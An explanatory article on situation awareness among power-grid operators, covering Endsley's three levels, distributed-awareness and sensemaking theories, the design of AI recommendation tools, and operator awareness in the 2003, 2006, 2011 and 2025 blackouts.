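# Situation awareness in power-grid control rooms and the effect of AI recommendation tools

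## What must a grid operator know, and what is situation awareness?

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. The term comes from aviation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, now apply it to many jobs in which someone supervises a fast-changing system through instruments, such as running a high-voltage electricity grid. Transmission system operators, the companies that run these grids, staff control rooms day and night. Here, "operator" on its own means the person at the desk. Some of these companies have begun to give their operators AI tools that recommend what to do when a line is about to carry too much power. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes this practice as still in its infancy. Such a tool could improve or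 worsen an operator's understanding of the grid, and judging which requires knowing what the operator must understand without it.

A grid is hard to supervise because operators can't send power down a chosen line. Power spreads over every available path at once, in proportions determined by the physics of the network. When a line fails, its power shifts almost instantly to the remaining lines, and any line that becomes overloaded may fail too. An operator therefore has to know what the grid is doing and what it would do if part of it failed.

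### Inside the control room

The division of work differs by country, and Britain splits it among several companies. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) forecasts and manages the flow of energy and balances supply and demand second by second, according to NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*, but it owns none of the lines. The companies that own the lines switch the equipment remotely from their own control centres. At National Grid, which owns the network in England and Wales, engineers watch over 7,000 km of overhead line and more than 300 substations (the sites where lines meet and transformers change the voltage), according to National Grid's *our control centre*. The teams can be small, and one engineer describes an energy team of four in NESO's *A day in the life of an Assistant National Balancing Engineer*.

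*Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a voluntary guideline from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), distinguishes four operator roles. A reliability coordinator watches a wide area, a balancing authority matches generation to demand, a transmission operator looks after the lines, and a generator operator runs power plants according to the others' schedules and instructions.

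Operators at each desk have a long list of things to watch, and the lists overlap. They monitor power flows because a line that carries too much current heats up and sags. Voltage has to stay within a set range at every substation. Frequency, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, falls when consumption exceeds generation. Operators also track which lines and generators are out of service, how much spare generation is ready, the alarms, and the weather, including solar storms. According to NERC, they should also know whether their monitoring software, including the alarm system, is working.

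When the grid exceeds a limit, or would exceed one after a failure, the operator looks for a remedial action. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, lists many. Operators can postpone maintenance, adjust transformers, switch equipment that raises or lowers voltage, or cut off consumers. They can also have some power stations produce less and others more, which is called redispatch. A topological action changes how lines and substations connect, so that power takes other paths, without changing generation or consumption.

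Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, as Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), writing from within the French transmission company RTE, note in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. Under the European Commission's rules, companies must apply such remedies as close to real time as the start-up time and the urgency allow. Waiting avoids paying to prevent problems that would never have occurred, but it means operators must also judge when to act.

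Much of the work therefore happens in advance. Europe's electricity market clears trades without regard to bottlenecks inside a price zone, so the grid company learns afterwards which of its lines the next day's trades would overload. Such an overload is called congestion, whether it exists already or would appear only after a single failure. At the two European companies in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), staff run one congestion forecast the day before and more during the day. They then look for remedies, and still choose the switching by experience. RTE's same-day forecasts in 2020 covered a few hours in five-minute steps. Britain's teams divide the period before real time into 24-hour, 12-hour and 4-hour stretches, according to NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?*. The shortest timescale is the minutes and seconds when equipment trips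 and alarms go off.

### From a meter reading to a warning

Operators see the grid only through a chain of devices and programs, each of which NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) defines. Remote terminal units, which are small computers in the substations, send in readings of flows, voltages and switch positions. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers these readings and carries commands back out.

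Raw readings have gaps and errors, and two meters on the same line may disagree. Software called the state estimator combines the readings with a model of the network to estimate the present state of the whole grid. It calculates the voltage at every bus, the junction where lines meet, choosing the values that best fit all the readings together. From these voltages, it calculates the flow on every line, including lines with no working meter.

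Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. It removes one line from the model, recalculates all the flows and compares them with the limits, then restores the line and tests the next item on a list of possible failures. This checks N-1 security, which means that the grid stays within its limits after losing any single element. N stands for everything in service. EU companies must run the analysis at least every 15 minutes.

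Under the European Commission's definitions, a grid is in the normal state if it is within limits now and would remain so after any failure on the list, with the help of available remedial actions. It is in the alert state if every flow and voltage is within its limit but at least one failure on the list would cause a violation that the available actions could not correct. It is in the emergency state if it is already outside a limit. An operator cannot tell the alert state from the normal state by reading the meters alone, because current flows and voltages are within limits in both.

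Under the same rules, the grid is in the emergency state if the monitoring tools fail for more than 30 minutes, even when no line is near its limit. Such failures are fairly common. North American companies reported 220 failures of control-room software from 2018 to 2020, and in 103 of them operators lost the state estimator or the contingency analysis. The median outage lasted about an hour, and NERC found that none of them led to a loss of generation, lines or customer supply.

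Human judgement enters this chain at several points. Operators correct the forecasts by hand for known biases and for influences that the model leaves out, sometimes under heavy time pressure (*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, 2025). They also have to decide whether to believe the data. Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, list the checks that experienced operators run in their heads, such as whether the power going into a bus equals the power coming out. In the simulated restoration exercise that they analysed, a breaker shows as closed when it is open, and the operators discuss sending someone to look at it.

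Operators need the most judgement after the software issues a warning. If it warns that losing one line would overload another, they have to decide whether the risk calls for action now, and which action to take. Marot and colleagues report that operators at RTE mostly explored the options by hand and tested their choice in a simulator before carrying it out. When there is no time for simulation, according to Greitzer and Podmore, experienced operators make a small change to the grid and watch what happens before committing to a bigger one.

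### Three levels of awareness

In 1988, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined situation awareness as "perception of the elements in the environment" within a span of time and space, "the comprehension of their meaning", and "the projection of their ...". Researchers call these levels 1, 2 and 3. Rival theories treat awareness as a property of the whole control room rather than of one person, but most of the writing on power grids starts from Endsley's definition.

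At level 1, a grid operator has noticed the flow on a line, the position of a breaker or a new alarm. At level 2, the operator understands what these facts mean for keeping power supplied. Greitzer and Podmore give examples of patterns that an operator should recognise: the grid cannot withstand the loss of one line, or a neighbouring grid has voltage trouble and is drawing support from this one. At level 3, the operator anticipates how conditions will change over the next minutes or hours.

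The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. NERC's guideline labels each control-room task with the levels it requires, but the labels are not always consistent. Spotting actual or potential overloads is labeled level 1 for a reliability coordinator and levels 1 and 2 for a transmission operator, although the wording is nearly identical. It is probably best to treat the levels as three kinds of knowledge that an operator may have or lack, without relying heavily on the exact boundaries between them.

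Situation awareness also differs from a mental model, which is an operator's lasting knowledge of how the grid behaves. Knowing that line A is carrying 300 MW is situation awareness, and it may be out of date in ten minutes. A mental model includes more general knowledge, such as that generating less at the sending end of a line and more at the receiving end relieves it. Operators need a mental model to get from level 1 to levels 2 and 3, since they cannot work out what a meter reading implies without knowing how power moves. Either can fail without the other. For example, an operator who trusts a faulty breaker signal may have an excellent mental model and still be wrong about the current state of the grid.

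According to Marot and colleagues, an operator needs months of training and study by hand to build a mental model of a different part of the system. With such models, experienced operators can usually tell which way a flow will move after an action, but Greitzer and Podmore note that estimating the size of the change becomes very difficult once the grid is in an unusual condition, and this is where simulation helps most, if there is time to run it.

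### Two lines at 60 per cent

An invented grid shows what each level contributes. Power stations in the north supply a city in the south over two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 500 MW. The lines are carrying 600 MW in total, 300 MW each, so the screen shows both at 60% of their limit.

An operator with only level 1 awareness correctly reads from the screen that both lines are at 60 per cent and that there are no alarms. The operator takes no action and could not explain why that is a mistake.

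An operator with level 2 awareness sees the same two numbers and understands that the system isn't secure, because if either line fails, the other must carry all 600 MW, which is 120 per cent of its limit. Together the two lines can safely carry only 500 MW, the limit of one line alone, so the present flow is 100 MW too high. The operator has the northern stations produce 100 MW less and stations near the city 100 MW more. Each line then carries 250 MW, and if one fails, the other will be exactly at its limit.

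Now suppose the forecast shows the city's consumption staying steady for two hours, then rising by 100 MW by the end of the third. The southern stations already running have only 100 MW to spare, and another southern station is idle and takes two hours to start. The operator with level 3 awareness sees that shifting 100 MW fixes the problem for now, but that the running stations will fall short in the third hour, when it will be too late to start the idle one. This operator makes the same shift and also orders the idle station to start. The level 2 operator learns of the second problem only when the flow begins to climb. The grid then stays insecure for about two hours while the idle station starts, unless someone cuts consumption.

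| Moment and action | Total flow | Each line | Remaining line if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, no action | 600 MW | 300 MW (60%) | 600 MW (120%) |
| Now, 100 MW shifted south | 500 MW | 250 MW (50%) | 500 MW (100%) |
| In three hours, no action | 700 MW | 350 MW (70%) | 700 MW (140%) |
| In three hours, 100 MW shifted | 600 MW | 300 MW (60%) | 600 MW (120%) |
| In three hours, 200 MW shifted | 500 MW | 250 MW (50%) | 500 MW (100%) |

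The sentence containing "if either line goes" belongs in level 2 because it describes how fragile the grid is now, which is part of what the present readings mean. It isn't a level 3 projection, since nobody in the example expects a line to fail. The operator does expect consumption to rise, so that belongs in level 3.

An operator can't tell whether a line is safely loaded from the percentage on the screen alone, because the safe loading depends on the rest of the network. If one of *n* identical parallel lines is lost, the other *n* − 1 must carry everything, so each line can safely be loaded to only (*n* − 1)/*n* of its limit. That is 50% for two lines, 67% for three and 75% for four. A reading of 60% is therefore too high with two lines but safe with three or four.

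Power divides equally in this example only because the lines are identical and there is no third path. In a real network, the loss of one line changes the flow on dozens of others by different amounts, so operators need software to calculate the changes. The example also ignores voltage, the energy that lines lose as heat, and the simultaneous failure of both lines. It gives each line one fixed limit, but many real lines can carry more for a short time. The European Commission's rules let a company rely on this if it has a remedial action ready to carry out before the time runs out. With such a plan, 120% after a failure might be acceptable, and the level 2 operator would be right to leave the power stations alone.

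An operator with full level 3 awareness can still make a bad decision. The idle station may fail to start. Switching equipment can itself cause a short circuit, a risk that the EU rules tell companies to weigh. There may be no good option left, or the best one may need the agreement of a neighbouring company that is dealing with its own problems. The operator with only level 1 awareness, meanwhile, will avoid trouble on most days because lines seldom fail. The biases that Marot and colleagues warn about include judging a decision by its outcome. Awareness makes good decisions more likely, but it has to be assessed separately from them.

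An operator can also make a correct decision without full situation awareness, which matters for AI recommendation tools. These tools propose remedial actions for an operator to accept or refuse. Suppose one recommends shifting 100 MW, and the level 1 operator does so. The decision is correct, but the operator still does not know that the grid was one failure away from an overload, and would not notice if the next recommendation were wrong.

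### Why the picture is getting harder to keep

In the two-line grid, the total flow was steady and known. If the northern stations were wind farms, the flow might swing between 400 and 700 MW in an afternoon, and the grid would move in and out of N-1 security with the weather. Wind and solar power also come from places that control-room operators can't monitor well. NESO's *Future of GB's Electricity National Control Centre* describes a change within five years from large power stations, whose output operators could see in full, to a system in which many renewable sources feed directly into local networks. Transmission operators then see that output partly as an unexplained dip in demand.

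New lines are slow to build, in part because people object to them, so operators run old grids closer to their limits. Familiar remedies may stop working as power flows shift, even within a year. Marot and colleagues expected that operators would have to consider 100 to 1,000 times as much data, in control rooms that already had dozens of screens. Earlier, Panteli and Kirschen (2015), in *Situation awareness in power systems*, had linked the size and complexity of modern grids to operators' difficulty in forming a complete and accurate picture, and they counted poor awareness among the causes of several large disturbances.

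The extra burden falls unevenly on the three levels. Measurement and state estimation provide level 1, and contingency analysis provides much of level 2. But the tools at RTE in 2020 proposed solutions for one snapshot of the grid at a time, and Marot and colleagues observed that operators therefore had to work out on their own what an action would lead to hours later. Operators had the least help with projection, which variable generation makes harder.

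## Does situation awareness sit in one operator's head or in the whole control room?

The operator in the two-line example worked alone, with every relevant fact on one screen. In real control rooms, information is more spread out. A colleague at the next desk may know what a neighbouring company plans to do, an engineer in a substation can see the padlock on an open switch, and the state estimator's database contains thousands of values that nobody has looked at. Human-factors researchers disagree about whether situation awareness includes all of this information or only what is in the operator's head.

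### A state of mind, a story or a network

Endsley defines situation awareness as a state of knowledge in a person, distinct from the process of acquiring that knowledge, which she calls situation assessment. *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations* (Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues, 2007) cites a review of 26 published definitions of situation awareness, about half of which describe a state and half a process.

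Endsley locates a team's awareness in the heads of its members. *Distributed Situation Awareness* (Salmon, 2008) quotes her as saying that a team has good awareness to the degree that every member has the awareness "required for his or her responsibilities". Shared awareness is narrower and means that members have the same understanding of what more than one of them needs to know. In a grid control room, this account predicts that information on one operator's screen doesn't help another operator who has to act on it but is unaware of it. If the person at the transmission desk hasn't noticed an overload, the line will probably stay overloaded, even if the alarm log recorded it.

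Guttromson and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory preferred a view called sensemaking, which they took from the psychologist Gary Klein and the safety researchers Dekker and Lützhöft. On this view, people in an ambiguous situation build a plausible story that connects what they see, and researchers should find out why that story made sense to them at the time. It predicts that two operators with identical readings can reach different conclusions, and that more data may not help. An operator who has seen a certain meter fail twice this month may well assume a sudden jump in its reading is a third failure.

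Their example is a state estimator at MISO, which oversees part of the North American grid. The estimator had been malfunctioning for hours before the blackout of August 2003, and nobody had noticed. A traditional investigator, they argue, would recommend repairing the software and retraining the staff. An investigator interested in sensemaking would look for ways to make such a fault easier to notice, such as cross-checks between instruments and between people. The contrast is somewhat unfair to Endsley, since nothing in her definition rules out cross-checks and her level 2 already covers understanding what matters.

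The third account, distributed situation awareness, holds that the awareness a task requires belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues proposed it in 2006 in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, which illustrates the idea with a fire crew. A handheld analyser measures toxic gas and compares the level with a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the display and decides to leave the building. The incident commander can't see the display, but sees the firefighter pause in the doorway and orders a change of tactics. Each has different information, and the crew responds correctly although nobody has explained the whole situation to anyone.

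Stanton and colleagues attribute some awareness to the gas analyser, with the qualification that devices have it "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information". They do not simply place awareness in the equipment, however. *Is Situation Awareness All in the Mind?* attributes that view to engineering and distinguishes it from a systems view, which emphasises the interaction between people and the things they use.

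The distributed account predicts that a grid control team can work well even if its members know little about each other's tasks, as long as they know whom to ask and can reach them. Stanton and colleagues consider the links between people and devices more important than the information any one of them holds. They also expect that making everyone share everything could do harm, because it adds work, delays action and draws attention to the wrong things.

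### Who knew what on a British grid

Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed situation awareness in command and control*, tested these ideas on a British electricity network with 341 substations across England and Wales and lines of up to 400,000 volts. Engineers would normally call this a transmission grid, though Salmon and colleagues call it a distribution network. The paper covers three scenarios. Salmon's thesis describes two of them in detail, both planned jobs, with 11 participants in total.

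In one case, staff at a substation in East London disconnected three transformer circuits, one to install a new transformer for a large customer and two for maintenance. In the other, staff took a line and its equipment out of service around a rural substation, with a party at each end of the line and another working in between. In both cases, an operator in a central control room gave the switching instructions by telephone, and engineers on site carried them out.

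The researchers worked out who held which knowledge in four steps:

1. Two observers sat with the control-room operator and one went to the substation. They recorded the calls and noted each action, along with the documents and tools that people used.
2. Afterwards they interviewed the operator and the senior engineers about each decision: what information they had, which piece mattered most, and whether they had doubted any of it.
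3. From the transcripts and answers they extracted items of information, such as "circuits", "isolation" and "switching instructions". They joined the items with labelled links, so that each pair formed a simple statement of the kind "X has Y". The result was a map of everything the team as a whole had used.
4. They shaded each item on the map to show who had used it, and an expert from the company reviewed the result.

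| Role | Items used, East London | Items used, rural site |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | 53 | 67 |
| Operator at a second control centre | 44 | 57 |
| Senior engineer on site | 77 | 84 |
| Second engineer on site | 77 | 91 |
| Contact for the overhead-line party | not involved | 43 |

The control-room operator coordinated both jobs but used fewer items than the engineers. Salmon and colleagues describe the participants' awareness as "disparate but complementary". In their account, the operator had a broad picture of who was doing what, why, and what they would do next, while the engineers had a detailed picture of the equipment in front of them.

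The operator's picture was also sometimes out of date. When engineers walked away from the telephone or out of mobile range, the operator had to rely on their last report, often without knowing exactly where they were. The work still finished safely, which Salmon attributes to good communication links, clear roles, a clear chain of command and strict procedures. One procedure required the engineer to write down each instruction and read it back.

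Salmon concludes that team members need compatible pictures of the situation, not shared ones, and compares them to cogs that have to mesh only with their neighbours. If so, designers might do better to give each person only the information their job requires. *Representing situation awareness in collaborative systems* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) likewise recommends studying the coordinated behaviour of the whole system instead of the individual.

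The study is good evidence that a team can share an understanding of a situation without every member's understanding being identical. It is weaker evidence against Endsley, whose definition of team awareness also allows people with different jobs to know different things. She requires them to know the same things only where their responsibilities overlap. The read-back rule is meant to produce that common knowledge, so that the operator and the engineer have the same high-voltage switch in mind before anyone touches it.

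The method also has limits, some of which Salmon acknowledges. It shows which information people used but not how good their awareness was, so Salmon judged that from the successful outcome and expert opinion. Both jobs followed a plan and nothing went wrong. An operator can probably manage with a picture that is twenty minutes old when everyone is following written instructions, but the study can't show whether that would hold while lines were tripping.

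### Is "lost awareness" only a verdict in hindsight?

Dekker and Lützhöft, quoted by Guttromson and colleagues, object that the deficiencies investigators call a loss of situation awareness are "artifacts of hindsight". After an accident, an investigator knows which of several hundred signals mattered and can easily list the ones the operator failed to notice. The people involved experienced no such gap, and to them it was often just normal work. Calling the gap "lost awareness" shows that the investigator now knows more than the operator did then, but it doesn't explain why the operator saw things differently.

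*Situation awareness* (Dekker, Hummerdal and Smith, 2010) raises philosophical questions about three assumptions underlying the concept. Roughly, objectivism assumes that there is one true situation to compare a person's beliefs with, normativism that someone can specify what the person ought to have known, and elementarism that awareness divides into separate elements. Normativism has practical consequences, because if awareness is a duty, losing it can become an offence. Critics of the concept point to a Canadian criminal case in 2013 in which, by their account, a court convicted an operator for failing to maintain situation awareness.

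A related objection is that investigators reason in a circle when they treat lost situation awareness as a cause. Suppose an operator didn't relieve an overloaded line. The investigator attributes this failure to lost situation awareness, then cites the same failure as evidence that awareness was lost. The psychologist John Flach warned against this kind of reasoning in the 1990s, soon after the concept became popular.

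Endsley (2015) argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that the criticisms of her model rest on misreadings. She rejected the charge that the model is static, saying that it includes a feedback loop in which people gather information, act on their surroundings and gather more. She also denied that it is a "strictly in the head" model. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed with her about the misreadings and strongly endorsed the concept of situation awareness. He also stressed the distinction between being aware of a situation and choosing what to do about it.

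That distinction avoids the circular reasoning because it means a bad outcome can't by itself prove poor awareness. An investigator needs separate evidence of what the operator believed at the time. A recorded call in which the operator tells a colleague that a tripped line is still in service would count, but the operator's failure to act would not. Researchers running a simulation can get such evidence more easily because they can question operators before anyone knows how the exercise will end.

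The hindsight objection still applies in a simulation, because somebody has to decide which facts the operator should know. For much of a grid this is uncontroversial, because a breaker is either open or closed and a flow is either above its limit or not. It is much harder to say which of forty alarms deserved attention first. Even solid proof that an operator held a false belief doesn't explain why the belief seemed reasonable. The sensemaking view is most useful here, as a set of further questions to ask once someone has established what the operator did and didn't know.

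Salmon, who treats situation awareness as distributed across a system, avoids blaming individuals by arguing that some apparent failures of awareness are really failures of communication. A person can understand everything others have passed on and still lack the one fact that matters. He cites an analysis of the shootdown of two US Army helicopters by American fighter jets, which killed 26 people. According to that analysis, proper use of the available communication channels could have prevented it.

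Endsley in turn objected to the distributed theory. She argued that displays and computers are sources of awareness, and that calling their contents awareness confuses the two: "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else." She also saw a practical danger in saying that awareness belongs to the system, because it would then seem sufficient as long as the necessary knowledge was somewhere in the system, even if it didn't reach the person who needed it.

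### When only the tool knows

An AI recommendation tool can turn this dispute into a design problem. Suppose a tool for the same two-line grid recommends the 100 MW shift to the south. The operator agrees, and the grid is secure. The tool also forecasts that the city's consumption will start to rise in four hours, eventually by 100 MW. Covering the increase will require the idle southern station, so the tool has scheduled a second recommendation for two hours from now, just in time to start the station. The screen shows only the current recommendation, and nobody in the room has looked at the forecast.

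Under Endsley's definition, nobody is aware of the coming problem, because the forecast is data and the operator lacks level 3 awareness. The system is aware under Stanton and colleagues' definition, since one of its parts holds the relevant knowledge and will pass it on when the operator needs it. The second description fits events quite well while the tool works. The recommendation appears, the operator starts the station and the grid stays secure.

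Suppose the tool loses its data connection after one hour. The operator sees two lines at 50 per cent and no alarms. Three hours later the flow starts to climb, and the idle station still needs two hours to start producing power. An assessor using Endsley's definition would have found this weakness beforehand by asking the operator what was going to happen that afternoon, while one who stopped at "the system is aware" would have missed it.

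Distributed theorists could go further, though. Salmon suggests using the knowledge map to work out what happens when a piece of information disappears. Deleting the tool from this map would show that no person held the forecast. An article in the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2021) blames recent accidents with advanced automation partly on designers who had not fully considered which information the automation must pass to people. On either theory, then, the designer should show the planned second recommendation from the start.

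The theories could still lead to different designs. A designer who followed Salmon might show the operator only what the current task requires and leave the rest in the tool. That is reasonable if another part of the system can take over when the tool fails. With a recommendation tool, the fallback is usually the operator, who decides on each action and has to carry on if the advice stops. Endsley's standard is therefore safer for deciding what the operator must know, and a map of distributed awareness is a good way to find information that is only in the tool.

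Sensemaking also addresses why the operator found the quiet screen reassuring, a question that neither of these assessments would necessarily raise. Perhaps an empty recommendation panel had meant "no action needed" every day for six months. On the afternoon of the failure, the panel looked the same but was empty because the tool had stopped receiving data.

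## What part did lost situation awareness play in major blackouts?

On 14 August 2003, the alarm system used by grid operators in Ohio stopped working without their knowledge, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Two hours later, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and in some parts of the US it stayed off for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) lists "inadequate situational awareness" as one of four groups of causes. The others were a poor understanding of the local grid's weaknesses, overgrown trees, and weak support from the organisations that oversaw the region.

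FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and MISO oversaw FirstEnergy's area as its reliability coordinator. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring grid, and PJM was its reliability coordinator.

### The alarms stop in Ohio

At 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. New readings piled up behind it, and no further alarms reached the screens or the printed logs. FirstEnergy had not set up an alert for when the alarm system failed. The server running the program failed at 14:41. Its work, including the stalled program, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on several wall charts drew flat lines, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

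The computer staff did know the servers had failed, because each failure sent them an automatic page. They restarted the main one by 15:08 and saw that its programs were running, but did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in. The rest of the system was still collecting valid readings, so an operator could have found every tripped line by paging through the displays one by one, but had no reason to do so.

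| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit trips | Knew, and asked other plants for voltage support |
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Unaware |
| 15:05 | First 345,000-volt line hits a tree, loaded to 44% of its rating | Unaware |
| 15:32 | Second line hits a tree, at 88% | Noticed falling voltages, but not the lost line |
| 15:41 | Third line hits a tree and stays out, at 93% of its emergency rating | Accepted it at 15:45, after a call from AEP |
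| From 15:39 | Lower-voltage lines overload and fail one after another | Knew something was wrong, but declared no emergency |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth 345,000-volt line trips and the cascade begins | Too late to act |

This was a level 1 failure, since the operators had not perceived that their lines were out. The alarm failure does not fully explain their lost awareness, though. After the first line tripped, the grid was no longer N-1 secure, because losing the second line would push another above its emergency limit. Only contingency analysis could have revealed that, and FirstEnergy did not run it routinely. It had not run it even after the generating unit failed at 13:31, when the alarms still worked. With working alarms, the operators would have learned at 15:05 that they had lost a line carrying less than half its rating, but they might well have missed what that meant, which would have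 been a level 2 failure.

### The telephone calls

People outside FirstEnergy's control room kept reporting trouble. AEP called at 14:32 to ask about a brief trip on a line the two companies shared, but FirstEnergy had seen nothing at its end. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the substation. The FirstEnergy operator, who was checking the callers' reports against an alarm system that had failed, replied that without any alarms he saw no problem.

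From 15:35 the calls came more often. Power plants reported voltage spikes, and an operator at the Perry nuclear plant said, "I know something ain't right." FirstEnergy's operators began to agree, but thought it was "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 one of them told the computer staff that nothing was updating and that "we've got something seriously sick". When PJM called at 15:56 about an overloaded line on FirstEnergy's own grid, FirstEnergy's operators still believed that AEP had "lost some major stuff".

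The recordings are direct evidence of what the operators believed at the time, which answers the charge of circular reasoning. They also show that the clues were much less clear than they look in hindsight. AEP briefly treated its own substation data as a fluke. A tree-trimming crew saw a line fail but reported the wrong one, and when the operator checked the line they had named, power was flowing through it.

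The control room's setup was part of the problem. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the transmission operator, and each kept a handwritten log that the others couldn't see. The room had no wall map of the grid. The task force concluded that operators rarely passed the critical clues to one another, so no one had enough of them to recognise the pattern.

### The regional coordinator's missing analysis

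MISO was supposed to notice what FirstEnergy missed. Its state estimator normally ran automatically every five minutes. At 12:15 its results stopped matching the measurements because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. He forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before he went to lunch.

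Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but by then a different line had tripped outside MISO's area, and the model was wrong again. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service. A call to PJM at about 15:30 corrected the error, but the contingency analysis did not work until 15:41, the same minute FirstEnergy lost its third line. The outage that caused the second delay had almost no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because it kept the estimator from working.

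MISO also had a simpler program that monitored selected groups of lines. It kept running, but its model still had FirstEnergy's first lost line in service, so it predicted no overload from losing the second. MISO did receive the signal that the first line's breakers had opened, but it appeared as a breaker alarm, and someone had to look up by hand which line it referred to. MISO found out that evening that the first line had tripped.

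AEP and PJM came closest to understanding the danger. By 15:35 they had recognised that the third line was overloaded and began arranging to cut 350 MW of scheduled power trades. Such cuts are usually 25 to 50 MW, so the operators spent time checking why they needed so much. The line tripped while they were still talking. A program available all afternoon could have shown that the cut would do little, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

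Cutting off customers would have helped. The task force modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, and found that cuts of this size would have kept the fourth line from tripping later, though perhaps not the third, which was already touching a tree. By 16:05 the necessary cut had grown to 1,500 MW. Operators had time to act, but those at FirstEnergy had no simulator training for emergencies and had never been through a major disturbance, so it is uncertain whether better information alone would have led them to black out part of Cleveland on purpose.

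### What operators asked each other

The transcripts of that day's calls run to 619 pages and include more than 400 speakers from over 50 organisations. Guttromson and colleagues went through them to find out what operators wanted to know about grids outside their own, then studied nine typical conversations in detail. They also analysed interviews with eight experts from the blackout investigations.

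Many of the questions were about whether a line was out, how much it was carrying, or what its limit was. Much of this information was, or could have been, on displays that the callers already had. Guttromson and colleagues summarise the finding as "information is available, but not used". Their interviews suggest that operators called because they wanted somebody to confirm the number, not because they were careless. A value on a display might be a measurement or an estimate, and it might be old. Neighbouring companies also ran different software and received different data.

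Operators also asked questions whose answers weren't on any display: what their neighbours had decided, what they were about to switch, and how long it would take. Guttromson and colleagues argue that operators would still need to call even with complete data on every grid, because a reading of a neighbour's line doesn't reveal the neighbour's plans. Operators need those plans for projection, Endsley's level 3, because they can't project the flow on a shared line without knowing that the company at the other end is about to change it. The researchers found very few tools that helped with this.

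The same communication gaps occurred throughout the day, including while operators handled problems unrelated to the blackout and during the restoration afterwards. This makes it harder to blame the gaps for the blackout, since operators evidently usually managed despite them. The interviews and transcripts also show that operators treated excursions beyond normal limits as ordinary because they happened so often. FirstEnergy's staff had described that afternoon's conditions as not unusual for a day of high demand.

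### Two blackouts with the alarms working

On the night of 4 November 2006, a disturbance that began in northern Germany split the continental European grid into three parts. It cut off more than 15 million households, according to Modern Power Systems. The German company E.ON Netz had switched off a double line over the river Ems three hours earlier than planned so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. Its operators judged from experience that the remaining grid was secure, without running the full N-1 check for the new time. When a line to the neighbouring company RWE approached its limit, they joined two sections of a substation, expecting the current on the line to fall, but it rose and the line tripped.

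These operators knew which lines were out and how much power the others were carrying. They failed at level 2 by not establishing how fragile the grid had become, and at level 3 by misjudging the effect of their own action. They also had not accounted for the lower protection setting at RWE's end of the line. The *Final Report* by UCTE, the association of grid companies that then coordinated the continental network, has separate sections on operator training and communication between companies.

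Within two weeks of the blackout, E.ON had blamed "errors of human assessment" and ruled out a technical failure, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006). That may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the company's procedures let operators take a major line out of service on judgement alone.

The blackout in the US Southwest on 8 September 2011 began when a 500,000-volt line in Arizona tripped. Within eleven minutes, about 2.7 million customers had lost power, including all of San Diego. The line's power had moved onto lower-voltage networks belonging to other companies. A joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator found that operators could see too little of their neighbours' grids to know that one company's lost line would overload another's transformers. At one company, the Imperial Irrigation District, contingency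 analysis showed beforehand that losing one transformer would overload a second, but the operator was not watching that display.

### Iberia, 28 April 2025

Lost situation awareness explains the blackout in Spain and Portugal much less well. The power went out at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 because voltage rose too high, which had never before caused a blackout in a European grid. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two from companies that the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors rather than a single root cause.

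In the half hour before the collapse, operators dealt with two episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between distant parts of the grid. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and the second from 12:19 to 12:22. According to Modern Power Systems, operators responded by reducing exports from Spain to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain, and changing how a direct-current link to France operated. The oscillations died down, and the voltage rose.

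The two effects are connected. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power. The operators cut exports and added lines, which left each line carrying less, so the lines raised the voltage.

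Operators can counter this with shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but they had disconnected some because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch each reactor by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

It is hard to say that the operators had misunderstood the situation. The rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected", according to slides by EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at Cambridge. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that by 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, the usual upper limit in Europe. However, someone looking for signs of fragility could have found them earlier in the day. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that voltages at several places in Spain had entered the emergency range that morning, and that they reacted far too strongly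 to changes in generation and to the operators' own actions.

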